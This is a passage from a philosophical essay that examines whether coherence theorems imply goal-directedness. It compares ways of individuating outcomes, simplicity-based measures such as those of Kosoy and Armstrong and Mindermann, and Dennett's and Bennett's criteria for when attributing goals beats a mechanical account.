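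Dreier turned this into a test. Maurice's four outcomes form six pairs, but he can face only three of them as actual choices. Nobody can offer him a choice between "home, having turned down Rome" and the mountains, because Rome would then no longer be the alternative. He can still imagine the two outcomes and prefer one, which Dreier calls a non-practical preference. Since Maurice ranks "home, having turned down Rome" above Rome, and Rome above the mountains, transitivity requires him to rank "home, having turned down Rome" above the mountains. Transitivity therefore constrains him again, but only in comparisons he can never act on.

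Mamou replies with another traveller, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because she gets homesick in Italy when she knows she could have stayed at home. Nothing suggests that she would rank any kind of holiday at home above skiing, so she fails the test Maurice passes, although her preferences seem no less reasonable. Another traveller with the same reasons might happen to give the answer the test requires, but that answer would not explain the cycle.

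Dreier has a reasonable answer to the first case. Mauricette divides Rome, not home, and her ranking runs from "Rome instead of the mountains" through the mountains and home down to "Rome instead of home". If she has the matching imagined preferences, she passes. But then the test can only check a division someone has already found. Filipović adds that the test is too easy. Any circle of preferences will pass if the agent has the right imagined preferences. Herb may well prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" to both Volkswagen and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen", so he also passes.

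Mamou thinks decision theory should not be expected to solve this problem, because it presupposes a description that includes everything the agent cares about. In textbook bets on the colour of a ball, for example, people are assumed to care about the money and not the colour. Mamou would therefore leave the choice of description to a separate theory. Filipović replies that Herb does care which shares are offered together, so a full description of what Herb cares about includes the distinction that makes his preferences transitive.

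Filipović suspects that every such rule faces this dilemma. If the agent's interests determine which outcomes count as different, almost anything is consistent, and if something else determines this, we need a further theory of what matters. He suggests dropping the fine distinctions between outcomes and accepting that transitivity is a requirement only in some domains. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument.

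We cannot ask a machine about hypothetical choices, but we can sometimes look inside it. Suppose a route planner scores each option only by the name of the destination. It gives "B on arrival" and "B after a stay" the same score, so an explanation of its behaviour that relies on the difference is false. The twitching robot scores nothing, so it has no outcomes of its own. These verdicts are sensible, but to reach them we first had to find out whether the system compares outcomes, which is a large part of what we wanted to know.

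### Wei Dai's groups of histories

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory, tried to rescue Yudkowsky's claim about optimised agents with a rule based on how agents come about. Every optimisation process, such as natural selection or the training of an AI, has its own standard of what counts as a loss, and differences in behaviour that make no difference by that standard can survive. Dai therefore suggested putting two whole histories in the same group if and only if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. Each group is then one outcome and gets one number.

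Suppose a robot makes ten twitches, each to the left or to the right. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. Shah's construction assigns utility 1 to the sequence the robot actually produces and 0 to the other 1,023. But if nobody and nothing cares which way the robot twitches, all 1,024 sequences are in one group and must get the same utility, so no utility function over the groups can single out the actual sequence.

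The result changes if the twitches operate a lock with ten switches and only one sequence opens it. Thieves and owners care whether the lock opens, so the sequences now fall into two groups, one sequence that opens it and 1,023 that don't. A utility function can favour the sequence that opens the lock, and a robot that produced it every time would look as if it had a goal.

The rule still allows some trivial attributions of goals. Suppose the robot could have sorted parcels instead of twitching. Warehouse owners distinguish sorted parcels from unsorted ones, so twitching and sorting belong to different groups. The rule therefore allows a utility function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to sorting, and any of the robot's 1,024 sequences maximises it. We can still say that the robot wants to twitch, though not that it wants this exact series of twitches.

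Dai's groups also raise a technical difficulty. They must not overlap, but even if one history is "not likely to be distinguished" from a second, and the second from a third, the first and third may still be distinguishable. A difference of a tenth of a degree in a room's temperature may matter to nobody, but fifty such steps make a difference of five degrees, which matters to most people. Whoever defines the groups therefore has to draw a line between neighbouring histories that no process tells apart.

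Ngo replied by quoting Shah with approval. Shah had agreed that nobody would build an AI with a really weird utility function, but had pointed out that this is an empirical fact about humans, or about the processes that build agents. Shah thought that coherence theorems add little to an argument once it relies on facts about which goals to expect. Dai answered that Yudkowsky's claim now had at least one reasonable reading that was not empty, though he wasn't sure what larger conclusion Yudkowsky had wanted to draw from it.

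Ngo is right that the conclusion now depends on facts about the world. This matters to someone trying to show, without any such facts, that intelligent systems have goals, but much less to someone judging a particular system, who will want to use facts anyway. One of the facts needed is that an optimisation process shaped the system. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong, general optimisation pressure. Shah would have said over 95%, but he also said he no longer knew what "optimised" was supposed to mean.

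### Outcomes from a notion of resources

The reviewer who called Shah's slogan misleading would base the list of outcomes on a prior notion of resources. The reviewer thought coherence theorems were trivial only when that notion was trivial.

To see how this adds content, suppose every move on the ring road uses a litre of fuel, and an outcome is a city plus the amount of fuel left. After three steps, a system that circles from A is back at A with three litres less than if it had stayed. If it has any use for fuel, it has done worse than it could have, and relabelling B on the way doesn't change that.

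Shah accepted that coherence theorems are informative in cases like this, but only if we assume that we know what the resources are, that the system has no preferences about how it uses them, and that it has preferences about other things the resources can affect. A vehicle that circles to test how long a tank of fuel lasts violates the second assumption. A night watchman who drives round three buildings seems to waste fuel until we add "someone has checked the doors" to the outcomes, which we do because we know what a watchman's job is.

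Broome's critics make a similar point. Filipović notes that money-pump arguments, in which an agent pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started, can support transitivity only if outcomes should be described as goods people can exchange. That assumption is fair for a commodities trader but not for Maurice.

The reviewer's E. coli example shows why a fixed list of outcomes is useful. If the bacterium turned out to waste energy, we would learn something about it or about the pressures that shaped it, and we might have a reason to look for a better theorem. The list must come before the observations, because an observer who adds a new outcome whenever a prediction fails will never find any inefficiency.

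### What each rule rests on

The four rules draw the line between outcomes on quite different grounds, and they do not do equally well on the four checks.

| Rule | Basis | Excludes some behaviour | Keeps recognised goals | Independent reason | Survives relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broome | What it is rational to prefer | Yes | Only if we judge them reasonable | Yes, but people dispute it | Yes |
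| Dreier | The agent's own concepts | Only if we can discover those concepts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wei Dai | The processes that shape agents | Exact twitches, but little on the ring | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Resources | The observer's interests, guided by what is scarce | Yes | Only if they are on the list | In part | Yes, if the list comes first |

All four handle relabelling better than the restriction to states does, because each has a way to decide whether "B on arrival" is a separate outcome. Broome would say it is not, because the new label gives nobody a reason to prefer one to the other. For Dreier, the answer depends on whether the system itself distinguishes the two.

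Dai's rule has trouble with the ring because it counts every optimisation process. Security firms care whether a watchman has just arrived or has been sitting in the same place all night, so the rule brings back the "has just moved" bit, which readmitted all eight policies. But the rule does handle Ngo's examples of the song and the thousand-year book, since musicians and authors care about those histories.

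We could count outcomes as different only if the process that made the system distinguished between them. If a parcel company trained the system and rewarded only deliveries to B, then arriving at B and staying there are the same outcome, and circling no longer fits any goal that the training could distinguish. But this narrower rule would also exclude many human goals, such as a musician's goal of playing a song to the end. Natural selection made musicians, and it has probably never distinguished between finishing a song and stopping a note early.

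## Favouring simple utility functions

A softer restriction discounts complicated utility functions without forbidding any. It allows a musician to care about a whole song, and a watchman about a round of three buildings, because both goals are quick to state. A utility function that lists every twitch of a robot is very long, so the discount should remove Shah's construction.

The standard measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the number of bits in the shortest computer program that outputs a description of x. A string of a million zeros has a low K because one line of code prints it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program of about a million bits. One can then give each utility function U a prior probability proportional to 2^−K(U), so that every extra bit halves its weight. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses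 the same measure to grade agents instead of penalising complex goals, and ranks the agents that can pursue the most complex goals highest.

### What an indicator utility costs

Let P be the shortest program for a policy π. Adding a few lines to P gives a program for π's indicator utility U. The new program reads a history h and an action a, runs P on h, and returns 1 if the result is a and 0 otherwise. So K(U) ≤ K(π) + c, where c is the length of the added lines. Conversely, a program for U becomes a program for π if we add code that tries every action and picks the one with utility 1, so the two lengths agree up to a small constant. If a robot makes 1,000 random twitches to the left or right, its policy takes about 1,000 bits to write down, and its indicator utility takes at most c bits more.

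Favouring simple utility functions rules out the irregular robot but not a robot that always twitches left. That robot's policy is very short, so its indicator utility is too. Shah raised the same problem for a proposal that treated low complexity as a mark of goal-directed policies: a policy of always choosing action A is extremely simple and has no obvious goal. The proposer agreed, mainly because such a system does nothing to ensure it can keep choosing A. Another commenter suggested ruling the policy out because its supposed goal concerns only its own output. That may be right, but it again restricts what utilities can range over.

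Total indifference is a bigger problem because it fits every policy, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) also notes, and a utility function that is zero everywhere is about as short as one can be. If we choose the simplest utility function that the behaviour maximises, we will always conclude that the system is indifferent to everything. To avoid this, we have to ask how much of the policy a utility function accounts for, as well as how long it is.

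### Policies too large to build

The reward-modelling co-author who had corrected Shah's construction thought complexity could still support an argument from intelligence to goals. A policy with no regularities is a lookup table, and a table covering every history would be larger than the physical universe. Suppose a machine receives one of two observations at each step. After 300 steps there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible sequences of observations, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any machine we can build must therefore have a policy with a much shorter description than its table.

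Shah answered that one could still build the randomly twitching robot, whose random number generator needs no table. He partly accepted the broader point. But calculators and doorbells also have short descriptions, and the argument gives no reason to expect the shortest description of a machine to mention a goal.

### Fernandez's shortest predictor

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected utility maximiser.

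Consider two Python programs that predict what the twitching robot will do. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that scores highest under the robot's indicator utility. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. If the twitches were irregular, the first program would have to be longer, but Fernandez expected a program based on the robot's mechanical design to still be shorter than the one that models the world.

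Fernandez also gave a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. You could work out a chess program's next move by hand from its source code, but you would usually do better to ask what you would play if you wanted to win.

Shah objected that this proves too much. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, and they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. A goal model may be our best one because we know very little, or because it predicts the system accurately in new situations, and only the second reason tells us much about the system. The objection is strong against the looser version but weaker against the version about the shortest program, whose length doesn't depend on what anyone knows. One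 participant in the discussion replied that a definition of this kind should count a mouse as an agent without implying that mice are dangerous.

The shortest-program version has a different problem, because length alone cannot distinguish the goal account from the mechanical one. A program that computes the best action for some utility function is itself a rule from inputs to outputs, so a mechanical account can include the whole program and be no longer than the goal account. Someone still has to read the shortest program and decide whether it models a maximiser, which may be as hard as the original question.

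### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, noticed a related difficulty. If π is the best policy for a utility function U and beliefs ζ, then "the best policy for U and ζ" describes π. This description has length K(U) + K(ζ) plus a constant, so π can't be much more complex than U and ζ combined.

Kosoy's first solution was to count computation as well as length. In a related discussion, a commenter imagined a chess system with a 100-byte test for checkmate, a 50,000-byte training program and a trained network of a billion bytes. The Kolmogorov complexity of the trained player is at most about 50,000 bytes, because it measures only program length, even if the program trains for a year before its first move. A measure that also counts time and memory would include that year of training.

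Kosoy's measure C adds charges for time and memory to the length of the program. It uses the logarithm of time, so that a brute-force search over n bits costs about as much as writing out n bits. The definition also uses a default prior ζ₀, which covers many possible environments and favours simple ones. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far the beliefs ζ depart from that default. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

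if E[U | ζ, π′] ≥ E[U | ζ, π], then C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

Every policy that does at least as well as π must take at least g more bits to describe than the goal U and the beliefs combined. If U takes 1,000 bits, the beliefs take 500 and the simplest policy that does at least as well takes 20,000, then g can be as high as 18,500.

Since π does as well as itself, we can take π′ to be π, which shows that g is at most C(π) − C(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ). For an indicator utility, C(U) is about the same as C(π), so g is about zero at best. A robot that always twitches left also has a g near zero, because C(π) is small. With total indifference, every policy does equally well, including the one with the lowest C, so g is negligible. Strange beliefs, such as the certainty about an unseen parcel that could explain why a system circles the ring, also lower the bound by increasing D(ζ₀‖ζ).

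A commenter objected that a small wrapper turns any policy into a reward function, so C(π) could never be much greater than C(U). Kosoy agreed that this holds for the contrived function, but replied that the definition discards that function for this reason. Other utility functions can be much simpler than the policies that maximise them.

Kosoy later found that the definition also works with K in place of C, if ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, a simplicity-weighted mixture of all computable environments. In that version, only an uncomputable policy has an infinite g, so g is finite for every real machine. Someone still has to decide how high g must be for a machine to count as having a goal.

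A prior over utility functions ranks only utility functions. But Fernandez compares a goal-based program with other programs for the same behaviour, and Kosoy compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the policy, so both proposals already include a comparative criterion. The Bayesian comparison of agents and devices by Laurent Orseau and colleagues also includes one.

### Splitting a policy into planner and reward

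Even if someone has goals, favouring simple explanations may not be enough to identify them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer who knows a person's entire policy π and wants to infer the person's preferences. Because people are forgetful and biased, the observer has to infer both a reward function R, which gives each state-action pair a number from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

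Any reward function at all is compatible with π, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. An observer might hope to avoid this by preferring simple pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann give three degenerate pairs that fit every policy:

- The indifferent pair (p_π, 0) has a planner that returns π whatever the reward, and a reward of zero everywhere.
- The greedy pair (p_g, R_π) has a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and R_π is the indicator utility of π.
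- The anti-greedy pair (−p_g, −R_π) has a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward is the same indicator with the sign reversed.

The degenerate pairs are simple because each can be built from the shortest compatible pair. Applying that pair's planner to its reward gives π, and a few lines of code then turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If these steps add at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. Any compatible pair (p, R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R) of about the same length, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. On the ring, MSM could belong to a system that wants to be at B and plans well, or to one that hates B and always makes the worst possible plan.

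Armstrong and Mindermann proved these claims for any language in which the conversions are short. They only conjecture that the pair people would endorse is longer than the degenerate ones. One argument for this conjecture is that an endorsed pair must specify exactly how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

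They conclude that an observer who knows the whole policy and prefers simple pairs still cannot distinguish the true pair from others that would lead to very bad results if someone acted on them. The observer also needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply these. This does not imply that people have no preferences, or that simplicity is useless for predicting what they do.

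Penalising running time does not remove the problem, because the indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy. Penalising only the planner's complexity or only the reward's does not help either, because every degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward.

For someone deciding whether a system has a goal at all, the indifferent pair is the most important of the three. It is a mechanical account written in the notation of goals, because it gives a rule for acting but no goal that the rule serves. Since it is always within c bits of the shortest pair, comparing complete pairs can never favour a goal over no goal by more than c bits. Kosoy's definition avoids this because it counts the bits in the goal account's utility function and beliefs but not in its planning, which often takes the most bits to describe.

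### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

One critic accepted the proofs but thought the intended pair might still be the simplest way to generate the policy. A degenerate pair would then contain the intended pair plus a little more, so an observer searching from shortest to longest would find the intended pair first. The critic also thought the argument would prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. One can always replace a good explanation with empty initial conditions and a law of the form "and then exactly these events happen", yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

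Armstrong admitted that the claim about degenerate pairs has much stronger formal support than the claim about the intended pair. He replied that the intended pair contains extra information, namely how far each action falls short of the person's goals, and that nobody has found a simple way to get this from the policy. He also thought that separating goals from biases seems easy to us only because we do it by instinct.

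He gives a better answer to the physics comparison in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, where he points out that if two physical theories make the same predictions, it does not matter in practice which one we use. With preferences it matters a great deal, because someone who tries to satisfy −R instead of R will do the opposite of what the person wants. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes attributing preferences to predict people from attributing preferences to satisfy them.

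The critic is right that R and −R are only approximately equal in simplicity, and a strict search might find R first. But that choice would depend on a difference of a few bits, and a different programming language could reverse it.

Later work shows that some of the ambiguity remains even if we fix the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply when an observer learns the reward and the model of behaviour together from one stream of data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents that discount future rewards non-exponentially, as people seem to. They found that such an agent's behaviour generally contains too little information about its reward to identify the policy that would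 be best for it.

### The choice of language

Every length in this section depends on the choice of programming language. Between any two general-purpose languages, K differs by at most a constant, because a program in one can run in the other with an interpreter added. The constant is the same for all objects, but it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one could invent a language in which the intended pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is enormously long. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

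Suppose a van always takes the best road to a fixed depot. A mechanical account lists the correct turn at every junction, each of which has four exits. A goal account names the depot and adds a routine for finding routes. Both take the map as given. Say the routine takes 2,000 bits in a plain language and 50 in a language with route-finding built in. The ring from earlier has one yes-or-no choice per city.

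| Place | Table of choices | Goal, plain language | Goal, route-finding built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 3 cities | 3 bits | 2,002 bits | 52 bits |
| Town with 512 junctions | 1,024 bits | 2,009 bits | 59 bits |
| Town with 4,096 junctions | 8,192 bits | 2,012 bits | 62 bits |

In the large town, the goal account is shorter in both languages. In the small town, which account is shorter depends on the language. On the ring, the table is shorter in both languages, although someone could design a language in which "go to B" takes one bit.

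As a rule of thumb, n yes-or-no choices take only about n bits to write out, so no account can save much more than n bits. If the interpreter between two reasonable languages takes 1,000 bits, twenty twitches are too few to settle anything. Fernandez was content that people using different languages will disagree by at most a constant, which is reassuring for a system with a long and varied record but not for a short test of a new one.

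### Where the simplicity lies

The Kolmogorov complexity of a policy doesn't depend on how a machine produces it. Shah compared two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by searching through the possible moves and the other by looking up its moves in a table. They have the same policy and therefore the same complexity. But if someone changed the winning conditions, the searching program could still win, while the table would be useless.

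Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which inspecting a person's algorithm would show what she wants. Alice has a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are negatives of each other. If we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when the estimate is high or low. They add that this works only if the variables in the algorithm mean what their names suggest.

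A system's goals may also be simple because of how it was made. If training favours short programs, it may favour programs that search for good actions, because one search procedure can replace a very long lookup table. This would give us a reason to expect simple goals from that kind of training, but the reason would be empirical and would not apply to systems made in other ways.

The result also depends on the describer, who chooses the language and the accounts to compare. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for description length, because the van's behaviour in the large town has a regularity that can shorten its description in both languages. The conclusion is much more plausible for the ring, where there are only three bits of behaviour and the result depends almost entirely on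 the describer's choices.

### Simplicity against the four checks

A complexity penalty on utility functions alone fails the first check, which requires a proposal to exclude some behaviour, because total indifference is a simple utility function that fits any behaviour. Kosoy's definition passes this check because it excludes some behaviour, including that of the random robot and the robot that always twitches left. But no policy on the ring can score more than a trivial amount, so the definition excludes MSM along with the other seven.

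That fails the second check, though perhaps forgivably, since a system with a more demanding route to B could score well. Songs and patrols are acceptable goals because they are quick to describe. Favouring simple utility functions puts complicated goals at a disadvantage, and many writers think human values are complicated.

The third check requires an independent reason, and a preference for simple explanations is about as independent a reason as any. But its justification is disputed. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued that learning theory supports algorithms that favour the most complex hypotheses just as well as those that favour simple ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he left out key parts of the theory, which rule out the algorithms that favour complexity. Even if they are right, learning theory would not justify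 choosing between mirror-image goals, because it is about prediction and those goals predict the same behaviour.

On the fourth check, splitting city B into "B on arrival" and "B after a stay" changes every length by at most the number of bits needed to translate the labels. A large gap between two accounts will remain, but on the ring a few bits are enough to change the result.

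## Second option: require the goal account to beat a mechanical one

Fernandez's and Kosoy's proposals already judge a goal account by comparing its length with a rival's. The comparative criterion comes from the philosophy of mind, where people argued about which animals and machines have beliefs and desires long before anyone applied coherence theorems to AI.

### A lectern that wants to stay put

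In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to what it is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

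Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them. By this test, everything seems to have beliefs and desires. We could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put.

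He excludes the lectern because the attribution gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The goal account of the lectern is short and never wrong, so accuracy and brevity are not enough to justify an attribution. Shah's indicator utility has the same fault, since it can't predict anything the policy doesn't.

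A chess program is different because a typical position has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, so an observer who assumes that the program wants to win can ignore the rest. Dennett also applies the intentional stance to thermostats, clams and even lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, and this was useful advice for protecting a water pump. Dennett doesn't try to separate real believers from things that are merely useful to treat as believers. The stance works at least a little in all these cases, and he thinks the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though very large.

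### A thermostat set to 68 degrees

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett argues that when a single mechanical account covers everything a goal account covers, the mechanical one should prevail and the goal account is false. Suppose we say that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees. We could instead say that its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70. This covers everything the goal account covers, without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal or anything like a belief, so Bennett rejects the goal account of the thermostat.

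His general rule, the unity condition, is that a system has genuine goals only if some class of its behaviour falls under a single goal account but not under any single mechanical generalisation. On a goal account, the system acted on each occasion because it thought this was the way to get some goal G. A mechanical generalisation links one sensory kind of input to one kind of movement, perhaps with a few adjustable parameters.

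Bennett illustrates the condition with a chameleon that catches flies with its tongue. It seems to want the fly and to think that flicking its tongue will get it. But if one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the direction of the tongue, thoughtful people would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" The case is different for an animal that gets food by running, climbing, digging, swimming or keeping still, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. The only thing these stimuli have in common is that each is evidence that something the animal can do will lead to food, and we can't state that without a notion of evidence.

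Whether inputs count as different depends on how the animal senses them. An animal might seem to us to recognise fear in many ways but always detect the same smell, in which case its inputs are all of one sensory kind. The condition also allows degrees, so it supports a goal account strongly if the account covers thousands of mechanisms and only weakly if it covers a handful.

Unity alone is not enough, as Bennett shows with the example of Joe. Joe hates about forty cities for forty unrelated reasons, and by coincidence they are exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" unites his hatreds, but gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he comes across. Similarly, a freak mutation could give an animal many separate mechanisms that all happened to bring it food. Seeing some of them at work would be no evidence that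 it had others.

Bennett therefore adds that a goal must support predictions about new cases. It can if there is a reason why one system has so many mechanisms with the same effect. Natural selection may have kept them because they bring food, or a designer may have put them in for that purpose. An animal that learns from experience can also acquire new ways of getting what it wants.

The addition matters for machines such as the program in Shah's example, which plays noughts and crosses by looking up its moves in a table. Here we count each entry as a separate mechanism. If a programmer filled in the table so that the program would never lose, a sample of good entries is evidence that the others are good too. If a random number generator filled it in and every entry happened to be right, a sample is no evidence about the rest. The two programs play identically, but only the programmer's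 table supports a prediction from the goal.

### Three ways to beat a rival

To say that a goal account "beats" a mechanical one can mean at least three things:

- Predictive gain: the goal account lets an observer predict behaviour that the observer's other methods can't predict, or can predict only with far more work.
- Unification: the goal account brings together cases that no single mechanism brings together.
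- Best account overall: the goal account does better than every available rival once we weigh accuracy, range and simplicity.

Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing goals to it doesn't improve our predictions. Bennett asks that the goal account unify cases and that there be a reason for the unification. The table applies each reading to the same three objects.

| Object | Predictive gain | Unification | Best account overall |
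|---|---|---|---|
| Lectern | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes for many householders, no for an engineer | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, unless the observer can run a copy | Yes for its moves, doubtful for its code | Depends on the question |

The lectern fails every time, because "heavy furniture stays where it is until someone moves it" predicts just as much and needs no beliefs.

The thermostat passes only on predictive gain, and only for some people. A householder who knows nothing about switches can predict when the boiler will turn off by imagining that the thermostat wants the room at 68 degrees, but an engineer doesn't need to. The mechanical account is also more accurate. On that account, the boiler turns on at 66 degrees and off at 70, so at 67 it is off if the room is cooling from 70 and on if the room is warming from 66. Knowing only that the thermostat keeps the room near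 68 isn't enough to predict either state.

The chess program is the hard case. As Fernandez noted, people usually predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win. But anyone with a copy of the program and a fast enough computer can find the exact move, and the goal account can't improve on that. The goal account is still the quickest way to predict that the program will beat a beginner, and it works equally well for a rival program with completely different code. So which account is better depends on whether we want to predict the next move or the result.

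Unification gives an unclear result for another reason. The program castles in one position, gives up a bishop in a second and pushes a pawn in a third. As arrangements of pieces, these positions may have nothing in common except that each move improves the program's chances. If so, the moves satisfy Bennett's condition. But one search routine chose all three moves, and it could be counted as a single mechanism. If a whole program counts as a single mechanism, though, no computer can meet the condition, because its program covers everything it does. Bennett's restriction to single kinds of input and movement avoids this result, but someone still has to decide how complicated a rule can become before it is no longer one rule.

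Two accounts often fit passive observations equally well, but an experiment can distinguish them. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes a test from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then conditions it to stop valuing the reward. If the rat was pressing the lever to get the reward, it should stop. If it keeps pressing, Dickinson calls the behaviour a habit. For behaviour to count as goal-directed, he also requires that the animal be able to learn when a different action starts to produce the reward, which Okasha thinks is too demanding. Okasha prefers the vaguer standard that behaviour is goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and intelligent-seeming that it can't feasibly be explained without beliefs and desires.

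### A physicist who can predict everything

If predictive gain is the test for having goals, a complete physics seems to rule goals out. A physicist who knew the position of every particle could predict a person's movements without mentioning desires. Dennett takes a sharper version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so clever that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. By tracking particles, they can calculate Wall Street's closing figures days in advance. If beliefs and desires only help people who can't do the physics, then from the Martians' point of view we have none.

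Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Someone who doesn't see this misses a pattern in the world, however good their predictions are.

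This shows that particle-by-particle prediction can leave out patterns, but not that those patterns involve goals. Dennett compares the stockbroker's order to a spark plug. Many different devices can do a spark plug's job, and understanding an engine requires realising this, but a spark plug has no goals.

His other example is better. A woman learns by telephone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her side of the call predicts that a car will arrive within an hour carrying two people, one of them with a bottle. A Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human doesn't need to know about the junction, because a driver who wants to get home will deal with most obstacles on the way.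 Goal accounts describe this pattern of reaching the same end by different means, and a spark plug shows nothing like it.

The reply does change the test, however, because the goal account gives the Martian no extra predictions and so has to beat the mechanical one by unifying cases. Bennett also appeals to unification when he asks why we shouldn't always prefer chemical explanations. He accepts that each of an animal's movements may have a deeper chemical explanation, but chemistry is unlikely to reveal anything that the animal's ways of getting food share and its other movements lack. The lectern still fails the test, because "it stays put" already describes the only pattern there is.

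### When the goal and the mechanism are both real

So far the two accounts have been rivals, but perhaps they needn't be. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) describes a mid-twentieth-century theory on which a system has a goal because of how its mechanism works. The system must be plastic, meaning that it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent, meaning that it makes up for disturbances along the way. A falcon chasing its prey and a heat-seeking missile both meet these requirements.

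By this standard, finding the thermostat's switch doesn't refute the claim that it has a goal, because the switch is how it reaches the goal. MSM on the ring road also qualifies, since it goes back to B if someone carries it to C. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke made a related objection, that the unity condition implies that a creature with only one way of catching flies doesn't intend to catch them. Bennett answered that such a creature meets his condition if it makes that one movement in response to a wide variety of clues, but that he sees no strong reason to credit it with thoughts if it responds to only one kind of stimulus.

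The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a goal account often claims both that the behaviour reliably leads to some outcome and that the system gets there by a certain kind of process, such as comparing plans. Okasha gives an example in which only the first claim is true. *Portia* spiders hunt by making detours around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of the prey, and they seem to study the ground before they set off. Experiments showed that they follow a simple rule about whether there are horizontal lines in view, which leads them to the prey by the most direct route. This finding refutes the claim that the spider plans its route, but not the claim that its movements reliably bring it to its prey.

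Bennett therefore goes too far when he calls the goal account of a thermostat false. The account is true, though it adds little, if it only claims where the temperature will end up. If it attributes beliefs and desires to the thermostat, a mechanical account explains the same behavior equally well. The two kinds of account can also predict different behavior. A spider that follows lines should go astray where the lines are misleading, but one that planned its route might not.

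If we judge accounts only by how accurately, widely and simply they predict behaviour, discovering a system's real algorithm need not change the quality of the account we already had. Suppose we explain a cleaning robot's route by the rule "keep the wall on the left", and its actual program turns out to be ten pages long and to produce exactly the same routes. Our rule is still the better explanation of the routes because it is simpler. If the real program does better on these criteria, it beats our rule, but our rule predicts no worse than it did before. This is right for accounts of behaviour alone, but an account that also described the robot's inner workings would now be wrong about them. The program may also contain instructions for situations we haven't observed, such as an exception for staircases.

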